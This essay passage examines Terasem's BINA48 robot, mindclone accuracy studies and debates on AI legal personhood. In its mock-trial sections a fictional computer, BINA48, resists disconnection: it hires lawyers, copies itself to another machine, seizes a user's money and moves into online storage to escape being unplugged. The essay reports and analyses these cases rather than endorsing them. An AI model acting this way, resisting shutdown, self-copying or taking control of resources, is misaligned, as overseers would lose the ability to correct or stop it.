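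Later additions made that comparison harder. In the FUTURES Podcast's *Robotic Mind Clones w/ Bruce Duncan*, Duncan said that BINA48 had taken part in a university course on the philosophy of love, and that the poet Sasha Stiles was influencing how it handled literature. In 2018 it helped to teach a class at the US military academy at West Point. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Sci-Fi* (2018), it also picked up some German while touring with Duncan, who speaks a little, although the real Bina speaks none. Yet in 2019 the Finnish newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that BINA48 stumbled in simple conversation despite having completed university courses.

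Duncan doesn't think the robot has to stay close to the person it's modeled on. He compares it to a child who comes home from preschool with ideas the parents never taught. That would be a good reply if BINA48 were meant to be someone new. But every addition from somebody else makes it a worse record of Bina Rothblatt, because a visitor can't tell which answers come from her and which from a poet, a professor or Duncan.

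He told the podcast that the robot is "not a proof of anything" and called it an illustration of the idea of uploading and reusing information about a mind.

### Whose knowledge did the robot hold?

The artist Stephanie Dinkins began *Conversations with Bina48* in 2014 to explore how a world organised around algorithms would affect minority groups. BINA48 was an obvious subject, since Bina Rothblatt is African American and very few humanoid robots have dark skin.

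When Dinkins began discussing what it meant for the robot to represent a Black woman in America, the Foundation found it needed more material. Duncan says it invited Bina Rothblatt back to talk about her family history and the racism she had faced growing up in California, and added those stories to the mindfile. BINA48 could then draw on them when somebody raised the subject.

This was a sensible response, but it also reveals a problem with the method. The Foundation had interviewed Bina Rothblatt, built a robot with her face and shown it to the public for years before going back to ask her more about an experience that had helped shape her life. She could have talked about it all along. A mindfile built from interviews depends on what the interviewer thinks to ask, and an interviewer who hasn't had an experience may not think to ask about it. Duncan told the podcast that an interviewer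 should be neutral and avoid leading questions, but a neutral interviewer can still miss a subject entirely.

Bainbridge's inventories reduce this risk by asking about far more subjects, though he still had to choose the statements. Users also leave things out. Novoa points out that omitting painful experiences from a mindfile might distort the reconstructed personality, while including them exposes private details. Most gaps in a mindfile would be much harder to notice than the one Dinkins found, which she noticed because she could see the robot's face and had reason to expect it to know certain things.

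The Foundation went on to campaign for diversity in AI, and Duncan told Inside Philanthropy that private companies had barely begun to think about it. He is less sure that a robot needs a fixed race or gender, and suggests that identity might become more fluid if people could move between bodies, robots and holograms. But he accepts that a robot presented as a particular African American woman should be able to speak about what such a woman faces. Dinkins took a different approach in her next project, *Not the Only One*. She built a talking AI from the oral histories of three generations of women in her own family, which let the family decide what was worth recording.

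### Marvatar at UCLA

On 24 October 2025 the Department of Communication at UCLA, where Rothblatt studied, marked its fiftieth anniversary with an event called The Bridge to Humanizing AI. Marvatar, a digital persona trained on Rothblatt's writings, moderated the event, and Rothblatt sat on the panel with Ray Kurzweil and members of the faculty. ElevenLabs gave the university free use of its software to generate Marvatar's voice, according to Leibowitz's *Humanizing AI through voice at UCLA Communication's 50th Anniversary*, an article on the company's website.

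Rothblatt and her avatar were therefore at the same event, which would have been a good opportunity to ask both the same unseen questions and have people who know Rothblatt compare the answers. The organisers instead wanted to examine how realism, tone and a visible body affect people's trust in an AI, and participants talked to the avatar to experience this for themselves.

An audience's trust in an avatar is worth studying, but it is poor evidence of how well the avatar matches Rothblatt and no evidence that it feels anything. A better voice can make an avatar more convincing without changing what it says. People also reacted strongly to much cruder technology. Two writers for Seven Days who interviewed BINA48 in 2013, when the robot could still lose track of a conversation, said it "felt like communicating with another species".

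### How close can an imitation get?

Large language models have made such imitations much easier to build. An early chatbot could say little beyond what its programmers and its mindfile supplied. A language model has learned how people talk about almost everything from a huge amount of human writing, so a builder only has to add what is particular to one person. By August 2026, a mother who travelled for work had built an AI clone with her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away (Landymore, 2026, *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*).

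Researchers have begun to measure how accurate these imitations are. In 2024 Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. People aren't perfectly consistent either, and when the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline score:

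0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

The model scored 0.71 when the researchers gave it only basic demographic facts about each person, such as age, sex and race. Much of the match therefore came from how demographically similar people usually answer, and the interview added the remaining 0.14. This makes the result less encouraging for mindfiles than it first looks, even though two hours of talk is far less than Novoa's 600.

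In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University ran a stricter test. They built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, which makes the twins a closer parallel to Bainbridge's inventories. They then compared the people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between people.

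The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer will match 80% of them without any information about them individually. This doesn't improve the correlation, which depends on predicting how people differ. Correlation matters more for a mindclone, because a widow would want her husband's answers rather than those of a typical man his age.

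The Columbia team also found that detailed personal data helped the twins capture relative differences between people, but did little to improve their predictions of a particular person's exact answers. Newer models may do better, and a mindfile with years of diaries and video contains information that no survey does. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that enough questionnaires will eventually reproduce an individual.

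### Rothblatt's timetable

In 2014 Rothblatt estimated that the first fully conscious mindclone was about 20 years away, around 2034. In an interview quoted by The Daily Dot, she said she expected mindclones to become real and common in one to two decades. She said a mindclone would probably "look like an avatar on a screen", which people could open as an app on their phones.

Rothblatt was right that people would talk to imitations of particular individuals on a screen, though this didn't require a robot head or a foundation in Vermont. Her forecast of consciousness has about eight years left, so it hasn't failed, but there is little sign that her own projects have made progress towards it. The Addison Independent reported that the LifeNaut team collected mindfiles and left others to develop the software that would revive them. Novoa, vice president of Terasem Movement Transreligion, wrote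 in 2025 that "no true MindWare currently exists". He suggests combining language models with ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thinking, but describes such hybrids only as early steps.

People may also disagree about whether the forecast has come true. Rothblatt's fallback prediction is that many people will at least believe mindclones are conscious. That requires only convincing software, so it could easily happen by 2034 even if no mindclone is ever conscious.

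## What rights would mindclones have, and how would the risks be governed?

In September 2003, at a meeting of the International Bar Association in San Francisco, Rothblatt represented a fictional computer, BINA48, in a mock trial. The robot head of the same name came later. In the story, which Rothblatt tells in *Plaintiff's Brief* (2006), the Exabit Corporation had built BINA48 to answer customers' calls and trained it to empathise with callers so well that they took it for a human. BINA48 learned that Exabit planned to disconnect it and alter its hardware and software, which would end its personality. It emailed several lawyers for help and offered to pay them out of the $10,000 it had earned moonlighting as a researcher for Google Answers.

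Rothblatt asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would keep the power on until a full trial. She argued that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for it, that BINA48 would probably win, and that Exabit would lose little by waiting because the computer was still doing its job. Her underlying claims were battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress and, as an alternative, cruelty to animals. That last claim was shrewd because the law already protects animals from their owners even though it treats them as property, but the law doesn't let an animal sue.

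Exabit based its case on ownership. Fonseca-Klein (2006), who argued for the company when the case returned two years later, listed its patents, trademarks and trade secrets in BINA48, and pointed out that no court or statute had ever recognised such a machine as a person. This was correct about the law, but it is circular as an argument about what the law should be, because a company can own BINA48 only if BINA48 is a thing rather than a person.

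The judge, Joseph McMenamin, denied the injunction because BINA48 lacked standing, the legal entitlement to bring a claim. He thought only a legislature could create standing for a computer, and none had. He then suspended his order so that BINA48 could appeal, which left the computer switched on.

### The computer moves to Florida

Terasem staged the sequel in Florida on 10 December 2005. In the story, BINA48 had lost its appeals in California and copied itself onto an identical Exabit machine in Florida. Fonseca-Klein said it was unclear where the plaintiff was, since BINA48 claimed to have moved but also wanted the court to protect the hardware it had left behind.

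Rothblatt now added constitutional claims. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery, and the Fourteenth guarantees due process and equal protection. Exabit was a company, so the Thirteenth suited her better, because it binds private owners while the Fourteenth mainly restrains governments. Both claims required the court to accept that BINA48 was a person. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Calverley defends personhood for machines under the Fourteenth Amendment. The thesis starts from functionalism, the view that a state counts as pain or belief because of the role it plays, so a machine with states in the same roles would have a mind.

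The two judges disagreed. David Silverman would have denied standing until there was "a change in the consciousness of flesh and blood voting people". Anthony Dutton would have granted the injunction because nobody could be sure whether BINA48 was conscious. He added that Exabit could ask for a temporary shut-off on agreed terms if it could show that BINA48 was breaking the law or deliberately harming the company's business. The judges denied the petition but referred it to a higher court.

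Dutton's view is appealingly cautious, since disconnection might kill someone and a delay would do Exabit little harm. But it needs to specify how much evidence is enough. Almost any chatbot can now produce a plea for its life when told to, and if a court protected every program that did so, owners couldn't turn off their software. Silverman's position avoids this problem by leaving the decision to voters, although they might make the wrong one.

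In a later mock case, the computer was the defendant. Charlie Fairfax, a veteran who had lost an arm, used BINA48 and a brain implant to win points in an online game, which he sold for $10 million. When he threatened to unplug the computer, it put the money out of his reach and moved itself into online storage, and he sued. Fonseca-Klein, formerly Exabit's lawyer, now defended BINA48. Her brief, *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48*, dates the hearing to 10 December 2006, while the anthropologist Abou Farman (2019), in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, dates the trial he attended to 10 December 2007. Farman reports that the audience cheered when the judge pronounced BINA48 a juridical person, and that nobody showed concern for the amputee. The ruling also exposed BINA48 to Fairfax's claim for his $10 million, because he could sue it only if it was a legal person.

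### Law before there are clients

The Florida hearings belonged to a series of colloquia that Terasem held every 10 December, International Human Rights Day. Rothblatt modelled them on the colloquia on the law of outer space, which began in 1958. In *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons*, Anissimov (2008) recounts her reasoning that lawyers for "futuristic persons" might have to give up assumptions about bodies, just as space lawyers had to give up an assumption about national borders because any satellite in orbit crosses the airspace of many countries.

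Much of the 2008 meeting dealt with cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Lori Rhodes, one of the organisers, had drafted a "certificate of revival" by altering her daughter's birth certificate, and suggested adding a B to a frozen patient's Social Security number and an R after revival. Such details would be useful if a patient is ever revived. Terasem's lawyers had no real case to check their drafts against, whereas the space lawyers first met a year after Sputnik had gone into orbit. The mock trials also couldn't settle the hardest question, whether BINA48 was conscious, because there was no computer to examine.

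### Certificates and divorces

Rothblatt proposes a sequence of official approvals for mindclones. She said in *Q&A with Futurist Martine Rothblatt* (Regalado, 2014) that the US Food and Drug Administration would regulate mindware as "a prosthesis that safely and effectively creates human consciousness". Psychiatrists would then interview each new mind for a year, and it would receive identity documents if it persuaded them that it was conscious.

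The FDA could probably judge whether mindware was safe for its users, but judging whether it was effective would be harder, because the agency relies on measurable results and nobody can measure consciousness. Approval would therefore depend on the same interviews as the documents, with the weaknesses already described for the assessment panel.

A mindclone that kept synchronising with its original would share that person's legal identity. According to The Escapist's review of *Virtually Human*, *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, the two would cast the same vote and get the same jury summons. Either could apply for a "no fault" separation. Once psychologists had certified that the two differed, the applicant would receive a birth certificate or, in Rothblatt's phrase, a "beingness certificate". One version could also start proceedings against another that had become self-destructive.

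In 2012 Rothblatt expected the vast majority of versions of a person to stay together. By 2014 she was comparing the relationship to a marriage, and Hiscott wrote in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones* that, by this comparison, as many as half might separate. If separation is rare, the law mostly has to deal with people who have a second body, but if half of all mindclones leave, mindware becomes a way of producing new adult citizens, each with a vote and a claim on another person's savings.

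### Slavery and civil rights

Rothblatt wants mindclones to have rights from the start because she expects people to exploit them otherwise. She told Hiscott that she did not want "to repeat 400 years of African-American history", and she told Regalado that she feared a class of "cyber-conscious slaves", since "slavery is profitable". In her 2011 lecture *The Geoethics of Frankenfolk*, she traces civil rights and the rights of artificial life together through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

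Rothblatt is right that a company that owned a conscious worker would have a strong incentive to deny that the worker was conscious, as Exabit did. The comparison with slavery is weaker as evidence about minds. American slave states treated enslaved people as property, but also prosecuted them for crimes, which meant recognizing that they could form intentions. People can doubt that software feels anything without contradicting themselves in this way.

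Since no mindclone exists yet, society could also decide not to make any. Abolitionists did not have this option, because enslaved people already existed. When Regalado raised this with Rothblatt, she replied that with hundreds of thousands of programmers in the world, it wasn't credible that none of them would make one. That may be so, but we also ban fraud knowing that some people will still commit it.

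Carrico, the critic who called uploading pseudoscience, also objected to talk about artificial intelligence in general. In a post about the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and his colleagues, Carrico (2016) argued that such talk has mainly belittled the beings who really are intelligent and whose dignity needs support. Minsky was one of the experts at the Terasem hearing that Farman attended, and the objection fits Terasem closely, because the lawyers who spent time on BINA48 could have spent it on human clients.

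Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, give another reason to think that robot rights would do harm. They think the better comparison is with corporate rights, which have mostly strengthened owners against workers, consumers and voters. If the customer-service computer of a real company in Exabit's position gave a caller ruinous advice, and the computer were a legal person, the company could tell the caller to sue the computer.

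Rothblatt could answer that a conscious mindclone would have a claim on us no matter how many other people also had claims. She would be right, and Carrico's objection doesn't show otherwise, because it is about what to do while there are no mindclones. For now, an annual conference diverts little effort, while a law that let companies shift blame onto their software would divert much more.

### Minds with no original

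In Rothblatt's later vocabulary, the BINA48 of the mock trials was a beman rather than a mindclone, because Exabit built it from scratch and it was not any person's counterpart. She still claimed constitutional rights for it. In her 2008 essay on bemes, she wrote "let all consciousness that values human rights enjoy human rights", regardless of its substrate or how it was born.

In her 2012 article on the mind uploading experiment, Rothblatt takes the opposite view, that a mind built independently of any person would have no legal rights, because rights come from human birth and citizenship. Two years later, in *Virtually Human*, she says that the maker of a beman has to raise it to a kind of digital adulthood, as a parent raises a child.

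Reading the 2012 statement as a description of current law and the others as proposals does not reconcile them. Current law gives no rights to mindclones either, so that reading removes the contrast she was drawing. The 2012 statement also overstates current law. The Fourteenth Amendment reserves citizenship for people born or naturalised in the United States, but it guarantees due process to "any person", which includes foreign visitors and, in many respects, corporations, even though corporations are not born.

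The better explanation is that she has two theories. In the first, a mind has rights because it is conscious, so BINA48 qualifies. In the second, a mindclone has rights because it is the same person as a human citizen, which excludes BINA48. A legislature would more easily accept the second theory, since it creates no new kind of citizen, but the theory depends entirely on her argument that the mindclone and the human are the same person. If a mindclone is a new person who remembers being somebody else, it has no human birth of its own and, like BINA48, doesn't qualify. The second theory also makes it dangerous for a mindclone to separate from the human, because it would give up the identity that its rights came from.

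The parental model of 2014 fits the first theory and has independent support. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if an AI like us in every morally relevant way owed its existence to us, we would probably owe it more than we owe a human stranger. But parents can't choose what their children will want, whereas Exabit could have built a BINA48 that wanted only to answer phones and would never have emailed a lawyer.

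### Votes, wages and wills

The shared vote prevents someone from making a thousand mindclones and voting a thousand times, but mindclones of the dead could still come to outnumber living voters. About three million Americans die each year. If each left a mindclone that kept its vote, after a century there would be about 300 million of them, more than the number of American adults alive today.

Rothblatt's answer, according to The Escapist, is that each generation will bring newer ideas when it joins the mindclones. But each year's newcomers would be a smaller share of the total. If the number of deaths per year stayed constant, the latest year's newcomers would make up a tenth of all mindclones after ten years and a hundredth after a hundred. Old opinions would therefore keep their majority unless old mindclones changed their minds. They might, but those who had changed a great deal would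 also be candidates for a separation.

Mindclones could also go on working and earning. The Escapist's reviewer imagines a job advertisement that asks for 70 years' experience. Families would face stranger problems, such as a patient with Alzheimer's disease refusing a treatment that their mindclone, with its memory intact, wants them to have. Rothblatt raises this case, but the reviewer complains that she doesn't explore it. Her theory that the two are one person makes the case harder, because that person would have both refused and consented.

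In the 2012 paper on revived versions, Rothblatt offers two ways to register a mindclone whose original has died. A court could issue a new birth certificate, or it could cancel the death certificate retroactively, on the ground that the person had never really died. The choice makes no difference to her argument that several versions can share one identity, but it matters a great deal to the family, because inheritance depends on it. A mindclone with a new birth certificate would get only what the will left it. If the court canceled the death certificate instead, a widow who had remarried would have two husbands, and the children might have to give back the house.

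### Cruel, ill and unwilling mindclones

Rothblatt accepts that some mindclones will be mentally ill and that others will be hackers, terrorists or serial killers. She doesn't think this should stop people from creating them, since couples have children despite the same risk. She told Hiscott that "the best defense against crazy mindclones is good mindclones," along with laws to deal with the bad ones.

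Good mindclones could help catch criminal ones, as honest people with computers already help to catch dishonest ones. But police need to find a suspect and hold him in one place, and a criminal mindclone could leave copies on servers in several countries. If you and your mindclone count as the same person and it commits fraud while you are asleep, a court must either punish you for something you didn't know about or admit that the mindclone is somebody else.

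Her certification process wouldn't filter out cruel mindclones either, because psychologists would be checking whether the mindclone matched the original person. An accurate mindclone of a man who bullied his family would pass, and would bully them too. In 2008 she also wanted the test to cover whether software understood and respected human obligations. That would exclude the bully, but it would deny a conscious being rights because of its bad character, which we don't do to humans.

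Rothblatt would punish deleting a mindclone, or locking a beman behind a firewall, as severely as comparable acts against a flesh-and-blood human. For a beman, or a mindclone whose original has died, this follows from the claim that they are conscious. It follows less clearly for a synchronised mindclone whose original is alive, because by her account the two are one person, and deleting the mindclone would destroy a day's memories but leave that person alive.

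She also doesn't expect mindclones to rise up if the law is slow to recognise them. She argues that they will think of humans as family, and that we don't kill our families. The Escapist replies that in American homicides where the relationship is known, the victim knew the killer in 73 to 79 per cent of cases. That figure is less damaging to her argument than it looks, since it includes acquaintances as well as relatives, and most people never kill anyone they know. American slavery is a stronger counterexample. Many enslaved people were the children of the men who owned them, and Frederick Douglass, whom Rothblatt cites, recorded the rumour that his master was his father. Kinship did not protect the enslaved, so it seems a poor guarantee that mindclones would put up with similar treatment. The Escapist's reviewer also notes that a mindclone that didn't want to fight for its rights would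 be a bad copy of most people.

A stronger argument for early rights comes from Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They expect advanced AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours, and warn that the conflict could become violent. They would let such systems make contracts, own property and bring claims in court, so that the systems have more to gain from trade than from fighting. Their argument doesn't depend on affection between humans and AI systems, so it also covers bemen, who have no human family to be loyal to.

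Rothblatt also worries about making a mind that never agreed to exist. In the 2008 essay, she says a "cyber-birth" can be ethical if the individual consents to it, can enjoy a good quality of life, and wakes up already understanding what has happened. Her example, cyber-Helen, planned her own transfer and so expects to find herself without a body. But the biological Helen signed the form, so unless the two are the same person, she consented on someone else's behalf.

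Nobody consents to being born, and we don't usually think parents wrong their children by having them. Testing mindware raises a further problem. To show the FDA that mindware produces consciousness, its developers would have to run it, and the early versions might be conscious and confused or in distress. Medical researchers can ask volunteers for consent beforehand, but here only the person who left the mindfile could consent, and the risk would fall on the software.

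### Geoethics

Rothblatt devised geoethics for animal-to-human transplants, which can save one patient's life but expose other people to the risk of a new virus. She draws on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who treated the risk of harm as a kind of pollution that technology spreads across borders and social classes. Geoethics has three requirements, which she calls consent, benefit and assurance (independent oversight).

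In the 2008 essay, Rothblatt applies it to the proposal that conscious software should have human rights. The people at risk are all those who might lose control of society to such software. They would consent through elected bodies or referendums. In return, each would get storage for a mindfile as a back-up, which she thinks many would consider a fair trade. Auditing firms, law firms or a new agency would check that developers kept to the terms.

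Assurance is the easiest part to accept, because developers shouldn't judge their own work. The benefit, a back-up of a person's mind, is poorly matched to the risk of losing work to mindclones. Rothblatt took the principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a clerk competing with tireless mindclones would want an income, which a back-up wouldn't provide. Anyone who doubts that mindclones are conscious would see the back-up as little more than a keepsake.

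Requiring consent is the most serious problem, because it conflicts with Rothblatt's comparison to slavery. It makes sense to ask a town before building a factory there, but it would have been wrong to let white voters decide by referendum whether Black Americans were people. If mindclones are persons, their rights shouldn't wait for a vote. They are also among those at risk, yet they can't take part in a vote held before they exist. Rothblatt would need to say at what point the public can no longer refuse a mindclone as a hazard and must accept it as a citizen.

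### The law in 2026

McMenamin said in 2003 that only a legislature could give a computer standing. Since then, several American legislatures have instead barred legal personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise it for AI or for other entities including animals, plants and bodies of water. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research group whose co-authored work argues that such bans are premature, also lists a proposed amendment in Minnesota against free speech rights for AI.

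Rothblatt might argue that Utah's ban doesn't apply to a synchronised mindclone, which on her theory is a human citizen in a second location, but a Utah judge would very probably treat it as a computer program. The ban would be at greater risk if a federal court adopted Calverley's reading of the Fourteenth Amendment, since a state statute can't override the Constitution, but no court has come close to doing so.

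Some plans would give software a corporation's powers without anyone deciding whether it was conscious. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run on its own. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) records that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. Terasem had the same idea in the 2005 mock case, where BINA48's side said that Terasem and three of its members had incorporated the computer under Florida law.

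Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, oppose giving AI either human-like rights or corporate personhood. They do not name Rothblatt in their abstract or introduction, and they are writing about today's AI systems, not copies of particular people. They argue that human-like rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, the swarm-like way these systems run would be the wrong basis for a person. They also argue that corporate personhood would be a slippery slope, because companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI in charge of a company would in effect acquire them all.

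A mindclone would do better than a chatbot on Hoel and Aguirre's first test. It is conscious by definition, and it is supposed to be one lasting individual with a past and a family. Hoel and Aguirre don't rule out artificial consciousness, so they would have to consider the mindclone's case. Copying is harder for Rothblatt to deal with. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, warns that AIs with a vote would soon outnumber humans because anyone can clone them. Rothblatt's shared vote prevents this only until the copies separate. Her year of interviews would slow the process, but a rich enough person could pay for a thousand sets of interviews at once.

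Hoel and Aguirre recommend building AI in ways that make consciousness unlikely and keeping every system under human control. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Aguirre's institute published, includes a similar principle that AI systems should not be "designed such that they deserve personhood" (quoted in *Artificial Persons*, 2026). For ordinary AI, this approach would address Rothblatt's fear of conscious slaves more directly than rights would, because there would be no one to enslave. It would also rule out mindclones, so a dying person who hoped to continue as one would lose that chance to keep other people safe.

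Rights and control may conflict less than this suggests. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could recognise an AI as a natural person and still allow the authorities to suspend it, if they stored its state and reviewed the decision. Courts already weigh one person's rights against other people's safety. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Dutton proposed a similar arrangement for BINA48 in 2005. Suspension would suit a mindclone, which could wake with its memories intact, but it works only if the authorities can find every copy. In the mock trials, BINA48 twice escaped disconnection by moving to another machine.
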